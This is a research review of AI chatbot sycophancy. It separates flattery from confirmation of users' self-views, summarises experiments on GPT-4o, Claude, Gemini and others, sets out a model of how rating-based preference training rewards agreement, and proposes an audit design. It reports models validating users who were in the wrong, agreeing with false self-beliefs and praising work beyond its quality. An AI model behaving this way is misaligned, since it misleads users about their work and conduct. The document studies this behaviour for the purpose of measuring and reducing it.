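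Both effects were smallest in the experiment where people discussed their own conflicts. People may be harder to sway about things they have done themselves, but that experiment also used more ambiguous conflicts and a chat instead of a single reply. It is the only one of the three that provides much evidence about self-views, because participants in the other two judged behaviour that was not their own.

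Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition. They compared affirmation with disapproval because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Their percentages imply that people with a conflict of their own rated how much they were in the right at about 5.2 after affirmation and 4.2 after disapproval. This gap would be the same whether the affirming chatbot raised ratings by a point, the disapproving one lowered them by a point, or each shifted them by half a point.

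A separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that disapproval, and not only affirmation, contributed to the gap in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,099 people discuss conflicts and compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. The sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Cheng and colleagues measured something different, which was how much people felt they were in the right.

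People trusted the same reply more when they thought a human had written it, by 1.09 points for integrity, but it changed their judgement of the conflict about as much when they thought an AI had written it, so distrusting AI did not protect them. But affirmation had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. Participants often called the affirming chatbot fair or honest, much as Rathje and colleagues' participants considered theirs unbiased.

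A person can feel in the right about one quarrel without having a higher opinion of themselves. The experiment also combined people who were already sure they had done nothing wrong with people who felt guilty. The affirming reply matched the first group's opinion of what they had done, but was kinder than what the second group believed.

### Becoming more like the chatbot

In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether people come to see themselves as more like the chatbot they are talking to. They asked 92 Americans to rate themselves from 0 to 100% on 20 traits, 12 positive (such as cheerful and loyal) and eight negative (such as selfish and cranky). Half then chatted with GPT-4o about personal topics and half about impersonal ones, such as why cats are popular on the internet. Afterwards, everyone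 rated themselves again.

The researchers also had GPT-4o rate itself on the same traits 100 times and took the averages. They measured how far each person was from the chatbot by adding up the differences across all 20 traits:

D = |s₁ − a₁| + |s₂ − a₂| + … + |s₂₀ − a₂₀|

Here s is the person's rating on a trait and a is GPT-4o's, both on a scale from 0 to 1, so D can range from 0 to 20. In the personal group, the average distance fell from 4.19 to 3.83, a statistically significant drop of less than two percentage points per trait. The impersonal group's distance fell from 4.55 to 4.38, which was not statistically significant. Only 13 of the 1,919 conversation turns mentioned any of the traits, so the chatbot was not simply telling people what they were like. In the personal group, 72% of people said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves.

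People who had longer conversations moved further towards the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.245. Participants chose how long to talk, from five to 15 minutes, so the length may not have caused the movement. People who got on well with the chatbot may have both stayed longer and changed more.

People whose self-views shifted more also enjoyed the conversation more. Li and colleagues explain this through a sense of shared reality, the feeling that two parties think and feel the same way about things. A shift of two points that most people don't notice is unlikely to unsettle anyone, so the finding need not contradict self-verification theory, which might seem to predict that people would enjoy a conversation less the more it changed their self-view.

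A bigger difficulty is that GPT-4o rated itself very favourably. It gave itself 11% for selfishness, compared with the participants' initial average of 33%. Participants whose self-ratings moved towards the chatbot's therefore usually came to think better of themselves, and the average self-rating fell on all eight negative traits. Flattery, or just a pleasant chat, could have had the same effect.

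The two explanations make different predictions only for the four positive traits on which GPT-4o rated itself clearly lower than participants rated themselves. Self-ratings on these traits should have fallen if people were moving towards the chatbot, and risen if people were coming to think better of themselves.

| Trait | GPT-4o (%) | People before (%) | People after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 65.4 | 70.7 | 71.1 |
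| Organized | 68.1 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Affectionate | 65.6 | 69.5 | 68.7 |
| Loyal | 81.4 | 85.3 | 83.3 |

Two ratings rose and two fell, all by small amounts. The decreases were slightly larger, but these averages combine both groups, so they can't answer the question.

The personal topics could also have raised people's self-ratings by themselves. They included an accomplishment people were proud of, what they were most grateful for and their most treasured memory. Nobody discussed these topics with a human or with a chatbot of a different character, so the experiment can't separate the effect of GPT-4o's personality from the effect of talking about good things in one's life for ten minutes. A gloomy or disorganised chatbot would make a better test, because people who came to see themselves as more like it would have to rate themselves less favourably.

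Li and colleagues also found that participants in the personal group became more similar to one another, and they worry that millions of people using the same chatbot could end up with more uniform ideas of themselves. Their data do show this increase in similarity, but their test treated the 1,035 possible pairs among just 46 people as separate observations. The increase may also have the same simple cause, since people who all lower their ratings for selfishness and crankiness end up closer together near the bottom of the scale.

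### Firmer but not higher

If a chatbot confirms people's self-image, their self-ratings should stay the same but they should become more certain of them. None of these experiments reports how certain people were of their self-views before and after. The unchanged self-ratings in the three-week study fit the first part of this prediction, but they would also fit a chatbot that had no effect on self-views.

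Even if people became surer of their self-ratings without changing them, this would prove little in an ordinary sample, because flattery can produce the same pattern. Someone who already rates their kindness at 95 out of 100 can't go much higher. If a chatbot calls them the kindest person it has ever encountered, they may ignore the exaggeration and keep the part they already believed, so their rating stays the same and they become a little surer of it. Flattery and agreement should have different effects on someone who rates their kindness at 20. Praise they believed would raise the rating, and praise they dismissed would give them no reason to feel surer of it. Only agreement should leave the rating at 20 and make them surer of it.

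In the political results, agreement made people's views more extreme as well as more certain. If self-views behave the same way, confirmation will push high self-ratings up and low ones down. Suppose 70% of a sample think well of themselves and their self-ratings rise by 0.1 standard deviations, while the ratings of the other 30% fall by 0.1. The average rises by 0.04, and a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the chatbot had flattered people slightly.

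An average of zero could be just as misleading. If the 70% rose by 0.1 and the 30% fell by 0.23, the changes would cancel out, and the study would report no effect on self-views even though nearly a third of participants ended with a lower opinion of themselves.

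## What training on human ratings teaches a model

Preference training relies on averages, which can hide large differences between people. A reward model with no information about how users see themselves can only learn which replies suit them on average. People who only want their self-views confirmed can therefore end up training a chatbot that flatters some of them.

### A formula for ratings

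Suppose a chatbot tells a user how good they are at writing, and the user rates the reply. Let e be how favourable the reply is and s be the user's self-view, both on a scale from 0 (hopeless) to 10 (brilliant). The rating is

r = αe − γ(e − s)²

Here α is the user's taste for praise and γ is their taste for confirmation. The first term raises the rating as the reply becomes more favourable. The second lowers the rating as the reply moves away from the user's self-view, and does so far more for a large mismatch than for a small one. This simplified model is meant for comparing the two motives. It is not a published result, and nobody has fitted it to real ratings.

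The rating is highest where its slope is zero, so α − 2γ(e − s) = 0, which gives

e = s + α/(2γ)

Users most like to be rated somewhat higher than they rate themselves. The gap is bigger if they care more about praise and smaller if they care more about confirmation. If α = 2 and γ = 1, the gap is 1, so a user who rates themselves 3 would most like to hear 4.

A reward model that isn't given a user's self-view, s, learns the average rating for each reply. If the average self-view is m, the single reply with the highest average rating is m + α/(2γ), which is 8 when m is 7. The table compares this reply with the ones three users would like best.

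| User's self-view | Likes best if α = 2 | Gets if α = 2 | Likes best if α = 0 | Gets if α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 9 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 7 |

When α = 0, nobody has a taste for praise, but the user who rates themselves 3 still gets a 7. If their writing deserves a 5, the 7 is flattery, even though it comes from raters who only wanted to hear what they already believed.

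This also makes it hard to infer raters' preferences from a chatbot's behavior. Raters with an average self-view of 7 and a bonus of 1 would train a chatbot to say 8, but so would raters with an average self-view of 8 and no interest in praise. So a chatbot that praises everyone is poor evidence that people like praise.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the raters are the users being described, that they all have the same tastes, and that they dislike a reply that is too kind as much as one that is too harsh by the same amount. It also assumes that they give scores, whereas in standard preference training they choose between two replies, which gives the majority more influence. Suppose three-quarters of raters have a self-view of 8, the rest have a self-view of 4, and all of them want only confirmation. The average is 7, but an 8 would beat a 7 in three out of four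 comparisons, so a reward model trained on these choices would tend to favour the 8.

Users may also want the truth. If q is what the evidence supports and τ is the taste for accuracy, the rating loses a further τ(e − q)², and the best single reply becomes

e = (α/2 + γm + τq)/(γ + τ)

Wanting accuracy reduces the flattery but doesn't remove it. For a story that deserves a 5, with α = 2 and γ = τ = 1, the reply falls from 8 to 6.5.

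Finally, training makes higher-scoring replies more likely, but it doesn't make a chatbot always give the highest-scoring one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* analyses an idealised form of training that multiplies each reply's probability by exp(βr), where r is the reply's score and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a chatbot calls a middling story brilliant 20% of the time, and those replies score one point more than the others. Training with β = 1 raises the figure to about 40%, and β = 2 raises it to about 65%. If the chatbot had started at 1%, training with β = 1 would only raise it to about 2.7%.

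The paper proves that weak training increases agreement with users' false beliefs if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. With strong training, a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high scores can have the same effect, even if most agreeing replies score badly. Measuring agreement with false beliefs captures something closer to self-confirmation than to flattery. It would count agreeing with a good writer who claims to be hopeless, but not praising a writer as brilliant when they know they are hopeless.

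### When the chatbot can see the self-view

A user can reveal their self-view by writing "I know I'm a terrible writer". A chatbot may also get it from earlier conversations or a user profile. If the reward model had similar information during training, it can learn what people with different self-views prefer, and the best reply is again s + α/(2γ). If the reward model can only guess the self-view, the best reply is that guess plus α/(2γ).

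With the original numbers, the user who rates themselves 3 now gets a 4 instead of an 8. If their story deserves a 5, the model's rating has gone from three points too high to one point too low. A developer who measured only excessive praise would think the problem was solved. The user who rates themselves 9 now gets a 10 instead of an 8, so the model flatters confident users even more.

A change of this kind doesn't prove that the chatbot is being sycophantic, because people often know something about their own abilities. If someone says they are bad at chess, an honest adviser who has seen only one of their games should probably rate their skill a little lower. After seeing a hundred games, the adviser should adjust the rating much less.

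### Quick ratings

In Swann's 1990 experiment, hurried people picked the favourable evaluator whatever they thought of themselves. A user who glances at a reply and clicks thumbs-up may be choosing in a similar way. In the formula, hurrying would reduce γ, because checking praise against a self-view takes time. Halving γ from 1 to 0.5 doubles the bonus, so the reply for everyone rises from 8 to 9.

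This is only an analogy. Chatbot users can take as long as they like, and those who bother to leave a rating may not be typical. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) shares the premise that biases in people's ratings can pass into a reward model and grow during training. But to show that rating in a hurry favours flattery in particular, researchers would have to collect quick and slow ratings from people with known self-views.

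### What people's choices reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 choices people had made between two replies, taken from data Anthropic had collected for training. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how much each feature affected people's choices.

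Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people chose. However, no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful replies. This result is closer to confirmation than to flattery, but the beliefs could have been about anything, and few may have been about the user.

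Sharma and colleagues also ran an early version of the feedback test that Naveed and Fain later used. Five chatbots gave more positive feedback on texts the user liked or had written, and more negative feedback on texts the user disliked. The formula predicts this shift in both directions when s is visible, although these users' opinions were about a text rather than about themselves.

The evidence that preference training caused sycophancy was mixed. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. But when the researchers used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from another model, the chosen replies repeated mistakes less often. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

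Crowdworkers also chose between a reply that corrected a common misconception and one that argued for it. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was hard to spot. They weren't the users who held the misconception, so the task tested whether they could recognise a bad argument. It provides no evidence about whether people want flattery or confirmation of their self-image.

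A newer study from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that people's preference for agreement is weaker than many researchers assumed. The study used an AI grader to judge whether users' claims were valid and how strongly each reply agreed with them. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. In all three datasets, the most common result was that both replies agreed with the user equally. People's preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right.

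Community Alignment contains the most conversations about users' beliefs about themselves. When the evidence didn't support such a belief, people tended to prefer replies that agreed with it less, by 7.7 points. Among American raters, the difference was 14.2 points for self-beliefs that were open to dispute. That second figure is rather uncertain because its 267 comparisons correspond to only about 89 separate choices.

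The category combines inflated self-beliefs with unduly negative ones, so the preference for less agreeable replies is not clear evidence against self-verification. A less agreeable reply to "I'm a genius" is more modest, while a less agreeable reply to "I'm a hopeless father" is usually kinder. The preference could therefore show a taste for accuracy in the first case and for praise in the second. Separate results for the two kinds of belief would show how much each contributed.

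Chatbot Arena's voters judged replies to their own messages, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers were asked to imagine that they had written the requests. Someone pretending to be a self-doubting user is rating a reply that neither confirms nor challenges their own self-image.

People may reward affirmation more when they rate replies about their own lives. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated affirming replies about 9% higher in quality than disapproving ones, both for imagined conflicts and for their own. Training on such ratings would make a chatbot more affirming. But the ratings don't distinguish people whom the affirming reply flattered from people whose self-image it confirmed.

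### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one case in which user ratings seem to have made ChatGPT more sycophantic. It released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

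The formula shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal mostly rewarded accuracy, with τ = 3. A chatbot that couldn't see users' self-views would rate the story that deserves a 5 at 5.75. If the new signal lowered accuracy's relative weight to τ = 1, the rating would rise to 6.5, even though users' tastes hadn't changed.

OpenAI's tests before the release also relied on users' approval. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, while some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off". None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and the company chose to trust the users.

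It is less clear whether the update mainly flattered people or confirmed their views. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the model "overly flattering or agreeable". Its later account added that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and reinforced negative emotions. Agreeing with someone's doubts about themselves confirms their self-image, but OpenAI didn't say how often the doubts were about the users themselves, or how common each behaviour was.

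OpenAI's account is good evidence that ratings from real users can contribute to sycophancy, because the company knew how it had trained the model. But OpenAI called the account an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal.

### Training for warmth

A chatbot can also become more sycophantic without being trained on ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to sound warmer and then tested them on factual questions. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The examples were 3,667 replies from real conversations, rewritten to be more empathetic without changing their content.

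*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average than that of the original models. The gap was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, such as London for the capital of France, and 11.9 points when the user said they were sad.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on most tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so the training hadn't simply made them less capable. Two models trained on cold, blunt versions of the same replies made few additional errors, and sometimes made fewer than before, which suggests that warmth caused the problem.

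These results don't directly test either motive, since believing that London is the capital of France isn't a self-view. But they suggest that ratings could encourage agreement indirectly. If people reward a reply because it sounds kind, training may make the chatbot kinder and, as a side effect, more willing to accept what users say. If someone is sad because they think they are a failure, a warm model might be kind and tell them they are wrong about themselves, or it might agree that they have failed. The factual questions can't show which is more likely.

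### Memory and profiles

OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o problem partly by offering more personalisation, arguing that one default personality couldn't suit everyone. That may be true, but personalisation also gives a chatbot more information about what each user wants to hear.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot conversations from each of 38 American students. They then gave five models descriptions of 10 personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the writer in the wrong, and counted the replies that didn't suggest the writer had done anything wrong. They tested each model with no information about a student, with a student's conversations, and with a short memory profile drawn from those conversations.

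With no information about a student, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such replies 30% of the time. Adding a memory profile raised the rate by an estimated 45 percentage points for Gemini, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, but didn't change it significantly for GPT-5.1. The profile came with instructions to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that these instructions may have mattered more than the information about the student.

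This looks more like flattery than confirmation. The students hadn't lived through the conflicts, so their profiles were unlikely to show whether they felt guilty about them. Llama 4 Scout even became more affirming after seeing unrelated conversations that contained nothing about a user. In the formula, these changes resemble a larger bonus rather than a better estimate of s.

A second test came closer to measuring confirmation. Two models explained political issues with and without access to a student's conversations, and the student rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Access to the conversations made no reliable difference overall. But when a model could infer the student's politics correctly, students rated the match roughly a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale. The formula predicts the same pattern for self-views, since a model can tailor its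 reply only to a view it can infer. Political views may work differently from self-views, however, because most people don't want a chatbot to praise them for their opinions on issues such as trade.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested self-views more directly. They wrote 3,298 messages from fictional users, including 656 that expressed beliefs about themselves, and sent them to 14 models. Without a profile of the user, the models wrongly agreed with about 30% of the self-beliefs, compared with 17% of the factual claims. Adding a one-paragraph profile just before the message raised these rates by 6.0 and 5.2 percentage points, respectively.

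Across all topics, the user's own profile raised wrongful agreement by 7.0 points, while a very different user's profile raised it by a statistically insignificant 0.35. The profile's effect therefore came from information specific to that user. Long personal conversations raised agreement by about two points, whether they came from the same fictional user or a different one. A long series of maths, science and coding questions slightly reduced it.

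Agreeing with what users say about themselves is self-confirmation, so these results are the best evidence so far that personalisation can increase it. But agreeing with a user who claims to be a genius is also flattery, and the published rates don't separate these users from those who say they are worthless. The fictional users also had much clearer preferences than most real people, which the researchers think probably exaggerated the effect.

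### Attempts to reduce sycophancy

The Meta study recommends collecting ratings from a more representative group of people and checking whether the data reward agreement when users need correction. Rebalancing the data could reduce agreement with users' false beliefs about themselves. But if most of the examples involved boastful users, a reward model might learn to be less positive about users in general, which would be a mistake with users who already underrate themselves.

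Developers can also replace human raters with an AI judge that follows written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the risks of this by training a small Llama model with criteria for 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Models trained to favour these values wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained to favour their opposites. For 20 values picked at random, favouring the value sometimes raised the rate of wrong agreement and sometimes lowered it.

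The wording of the criteria could also determine which kind of sycophancy a model learns. One set rewarded replies that treat the user "as the authority on their own situation", while another rewarded replies that affirm "positive outcomes" and encourage the user's goals. If a user wrote that they would never be any good with people, the first set would favour agreement and the second reassurance. The study measured only wrongful agreement, so it would have detected the first kind of sycophancy more easily than the second.

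Some developers have clearly made progress. When the 14 models were given no profile, their rates of wrongful agreement ranged from 0.2% for the best Claude model to 48% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study doesn't report what the companies did differently, and newer models have replaced many of those it tested.

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, found signs that the progress may be narrow. He asked 106 models, including several from autumn 2026, yes-or-no questions about 20 personal decisions, such as what to call a cat. In most of the large model families, newer models were less likely to agree when a user wrote "Luna is the better choice, right?" than when the user asked neutrally whether Luna was better. But when the user said they had already settled on Luna, agreement rose by 24 percentage points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

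Parikh also tested four families of models with published versions from different stages of training. In all four, training after the initial stage made the models more likely to agree with a choice the user had settled on. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect of the user saying they had decided rose from 19 to 42 points during a stage that trains directly on preferences between replies. This is some of the clearest evidence that preference training increases deference, but choosing a cat's name is different from holding a view of oneself. A similar test could compare "I'm a bad writer, right?" with "I've accepted that I'm a bad writer", and check whether models that disagree with the first still agree with the second.

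## How to measure flattery and self-confirmation in a model's replies

Tests of social sycophancy usually compare how often models and people take a user's side, but they don't record what users believe about themselves. To separate flattery from self-confirmation, a test has to change the user's stated self-view while keeping their work or behaviour the same.

### Saving the user's face

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the main benchmark for social sycophancy, builds on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the image of themselves that people want to maintain in front of others. It defines social sycophancy as protecting a user's face too much, either by affirming the user or by avoiding anything that might challenge them.

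The researchers tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and had GPT-4o label each reply as sycophantic or not. The first three rows of the table cover 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, which people had also answered. The last row uses pairs of stories about conflicts and has no human figure.

| Measure | What counts as sycophantic | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
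| Validation | Telling users that their feelings or views are right | 72% | 22% |
| Indirectness | Hedging instead of giving clear advice | 84% | 21% |
| Framing | Accepting the user's description of the situation | 88% | 60% |
| Moral | Clearing both parties to a conflict when each asks | 48% | – |

For the first three measures, a model's score is its rate minus the human rate. Human advice is a convenient baseline but not necessarily an ideal one, because people who accept 60% of users' framings may be too accepting themselves. The gap was just as large on 2,000 Reddit posts where affirmation was harder to defend because the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Models validated these writers 50 percentage points more often than the top-voted commenters did.

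For the moral measure, the researchers took 1,591 conflicts in which the forum had cleared the writer, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's side. Models could answer only that the person asking was or wasn't in the wrong. How often they cleared both parties ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama-3-8B. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calls clearing both parties the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because it requires inconsistent judgements.

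However, the inconsistency may come from leniency, or from accepting whichever side of the story the model receives, rather than from a tendency to please whoever is asking. When the researchers rewrote the stories in the third person, GPT-4o's rate of clearing both parties fell only from 40% to 35%, and Llama-3.3-70B's went from 67% to 68%. Their rates of validating both parties fell much further, from 69% to 29% for GPT-4o and from 57% to 4% for Llama. Whether the user was a party to the conflict therefore affected the models' warm language much more than their verdicts. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) found less moral sycophancy in DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering.

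### A user who thinks they did wrong

The *Science* paper with the quarrel experiments also includes a survey of 11 models, in which Cheng and colleagues report that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", a difference in percentage points. An earlier version of the paper gives the underlying counts for general requests for advice. Among replies that took a clear stand, people approved of the user's action 39% of the time and models about 87%, so models approved more than twice as often.

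However, most replies took no clear stand. GPT-4o sorted the replies into explicit approval, explicit disapproval, implicit approval and neutral. The headline rate leaves out the last two groups, which made up 69% of the human replies and between 57% and 86% of each model's. Excluding them was reasonable, because two human annotators agreed on only 49% of replies when they used all four labels, but on 84% when they had to choose between explicit approval and disapproval.

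Across all replies, the published counts imply that models explicitly approved 25% of the time and people 12%. Models explicitly disapproved only 3% of the time, compared with 19% for people. Much of the gap between models and people comes from how rarely the models criticised anyone, which a test that measured only praise would miss.

The same paper gives the example of a user who thinks they did something wrong and a model that tells them they didn't. This reply contradicts the user, so it is reassurance, not self-confirmation, and it is flattery only if the user did behave badly. The self-confirming reply would be "Yes, you did", which the survey would count as disapproval and so as evidence against sycophancy. A chatbot that agreed with every user who felt guilty would score better than one that correctly told some of them they had done nothing wrong.

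Suppose a user who forgot one birthday writes "I've been a terrible friend". The table shows how the existing measures would probably score two replies, based on each measure's definition.

| Measure | "You haven't. You did what was right for you." | "Yes, you've been a terrible friend." |
|---|---|---|
| The survey's approval rate | Sycophantic | Not sycophantic |
| ELEPHANT's validation measure | Sycophantic | Unclear |
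| ELEPHANT's framing measure | Not sycophantic | Sycophantic |

The measures disagree because face is the self-image a person wants, while self-verification concerns the one they already have. A guilty user presumably wants to look innocent, so a measure based on face will mostly count reassurance. Only the framing measure would reliably detect the second reply, but it also counts replies that accept claims about other people, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me".

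Training a model only to reassure people less may leave self-confirmation in place. The model might stop comforting guilty users but still often accept their account of themselves. Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer less validating replies to prompts where people hadn't offered validation. On general advice, its validation rate fell from 59 points above the human rate to 12 points below it, but its framing score fell only from 30 to 27. On a separate set of statements with questionable assumptions, the framing score fell further, from 32 to 11.

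### What models assume users want

A model's assumptions about what a self-critical user wants may affect whether it reassures them or agrees with their criticism. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) prompted models to describe the writer of a message and to score nine possible assumptions about that person from 0 to 1. They use "assumption" as shorthand and don't claim that models have beliefs.

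In the descriptions for prompts about personal conflicts and advice, the most common two-word phrase was "seeking validation". One user asked whether they were wrong to tell a colleague that it's unhealthy to be fat, and admitted they shouldn't have given the advice. Llama-3.3-70B described this user as looking for reassurance, but gave a higher score to the assumption that they wanted an objective judgement.

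Two of the nine assumptions are that the user wants validation and that the user is right. Both favour praise when someone boasts, but when someone criticises themselves, the first favours reassuring them and the second favours agreeing with the criticism. The study provides some evidence that different assumptions lead to different kinds of sycophancy. Validating replies were most common when models assumed the user wanted emotional support (a correlation of 0.62), and models accepted the user's framing more often when they assumed the user was right (0.47).

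The researchers then tested whether changing an assumption changes the reply. They trained probes, which are simple formulas that predict an assumption's score from a model's internal activity. Each probe supplies a direction v, and adding a multiple of it to the activity h while the model writes,

h′ = h + αv,

strengthens the assumption if α is positive and weakens it if α is negative. Strengthening the assumption that users wanted support or validation generally made replies more validating, while strengthening the assumption that they wanted information or practical help made them less so. The effect on framing was small. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may have picked up related features of the wording instead of the assumptions themselves.

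The researchers attribute the assumptions to training data in which people talk to other people. When annotators read 48 messages written to hint at a wish for validation, they judged in 94% of cases that the writer mainly wanted reassurance or emotional support. When they imagined sending the same messages to an AI, they expected mainly that kind of support in 58% of cases. For 50 Reddit posts, the figures were 68% and 54%.

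One question asked what the writer was seeking and the other asked what the annotators themselves would expect, so the questions differed in more than the listener. Someone might want comfort from an AI without expecting any. In a second task with more closely matched wording, people also expected more information from AI. Still, more than half of the answers about AI in the first task favoured reassurance or emotional support, so a model that treats self-criticism as a request for comfort will often be right.

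### Small changes in wording

A test must also put the self-view into words, and small differences in wording can change the result. In Parikh's study of 106 models, users asked about a choice between two cat names. "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" drew more agreement than "Luna is the better choice, right?" in 103 models, and the average gap was 27 points. Part of the gap may arise because "maybe" weakens the claim, so a model can agree that either name may be better. But the gap was still 21 points when users asked whether they should go with Luna, which doesn't require comparing the names.

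The neutral question matters too. The table shows average rates of agreement for three versions of the question, and how much "right?" changed them.

| Neutral question | Neutral | With "right?" | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? | 48% | 41% | −7.1 |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | −1.4 |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71% | 54% | −17.0 |

The same models look almost unaffected by "right?" in the second row and strongly resistant to it in the third. Parikh concludes that comparing two cues within the same sentence is safer than subtracting a neutral baseline. A test of self-views would therefore use a sentence such as "I think I'm a … writer" and change only the missing word.

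Parikh also asked about both options in every pair, so that a model's own preference for Luna or Willow would cancel out. The models could reply only yes or no, so he didn't need an AI judge that might itself be sycophantic. But a "no" could mean either disagreement or a refusal to choose. Among 47 longer replies that opened with "no", a human reader classed 24 as refusals or "it depends".

### Separating the kinds with a regression

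*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) measures agreement and praise separately. It counts agreement as sycophantic when a model repeats a user's false claim even though it would otherwise give a different answer. It counts exaggerated compliments as sycophantic praise whether or not the claim is true. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that most of the excessive praise was for the outcome of the user's work. But agreeing with a claim about arithmetic is different from agreeing with users' views of themselves, and no known audit varies both what users think of their ability and how good their work is.

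Such an audit could use short stories. A group of experienced readers rates each story from 0 to 10, and the average is its quality, q. The researcher shows the same story to a chatbot in separate conversations, with the user describing themselves as a poor writer in some and a brilliant one in others. Another group of people converts these descriptions into a self-view, s, on the same scale. The chatbot's rating is its evaluation, e, and the researcher fits the equation

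e = a + bs + cq.

The coefficient b measures self-confirmation, which is how much the rating rises when the user's self-view rises by one point and the story stays the same. The coefficient c measures sensitivity to the evidence, which is how much the rating rises when the story improves by one point and the self-view stays the same. The constant a is the amount the chatbot adds to everyone's rating. Flattery is the average of e − q, the amount by which ratings exceed the quality of the work.

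If two users who rate themselves 3 and 9 each submit a story of quality 6, a flatterer might rate both stories 9, a confirmer would give 3 and 9, and an accurate judge would give both 6. The table also includes stories of quality 3 and 9, because estimating the effect of quality requires stories that differ in quality. It adds a chatbot that always says 6 and one that mixes several tendencies. Each cell gives the rating for the doubting user, then the rating for the confident one.

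| Chatbot | Quality 3 | Quality 6 | Quality 9 | b | c | Average of e − q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatterer | 9, 9 | 9, 9 | 9, 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Confirmer | 3, 9 | 3, 9 | 3, 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Accurate judge | 3, 3 | 6, 6 | 9, 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always says 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 4, 7 | 5.5, 8.5 | 7, 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The confirmer and the accurate judge have the same average but differ in b and c. The chatbot that always says 6 isn't sycophantic on any measure, but it is useless as a critic, and only c shows this. The mixed chatbot follows the equation e = 1 + 0.5s + 0.5q, so it flatters everyone slightly and gives users' opinions of themselves as much weight as the stories.

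The measure of flattery depends on which users are tested. By the equation, the average of e − q is a + bs̄ + (c − 1)q̄, where s̄ and q̄ are the average self-view and quality. If every user rated themselves 9, the confirmer would always give a 9 and score 3 for flattery, the same as the flatterer. Making the average self-view equal to the average quality prevents this. The researcher should also report e − q separately for weak and strong stories, because overrating the weak ones can cancel out underrating the strong ones.

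Fitting a straight line can also miss reassurance. Suppose a chatbot rates a story of quality 6 at 6 when users say nothing about themselves, but at 8 when they say they are either poor or brilliant writers. It has comforted the self-critical users and indulged the confident ones, yet b is zero because the two groups get the same rating. The test therefore also needs conversations in which users express no self-view, ideally with several neutral wordings. As in a critical test with people, the users who doubt themselves are the informative ones. If their self-criticism raises the rating above the neutral one, the chatbot is reassuring them, and if it lowers the rating, the chatbot is deferring to them.

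### When a self-description is evidence

A self-description is evidence too, so an honest judge should give it some weight. How much depends on what else the judge has seen. Suppose the question is how good a writer someone is, and each story the chatbot reads gives an estimate with an error variance of σ². The person's self-view is another estimate, with an error variance of τ². If the errors are independent and the chatbot knows nothing else, it should weight each estimate by the inverse of its variance. After n stories, the weight on the self-view should be

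b = (1/τ²) / (1/τ² + n/σ²).

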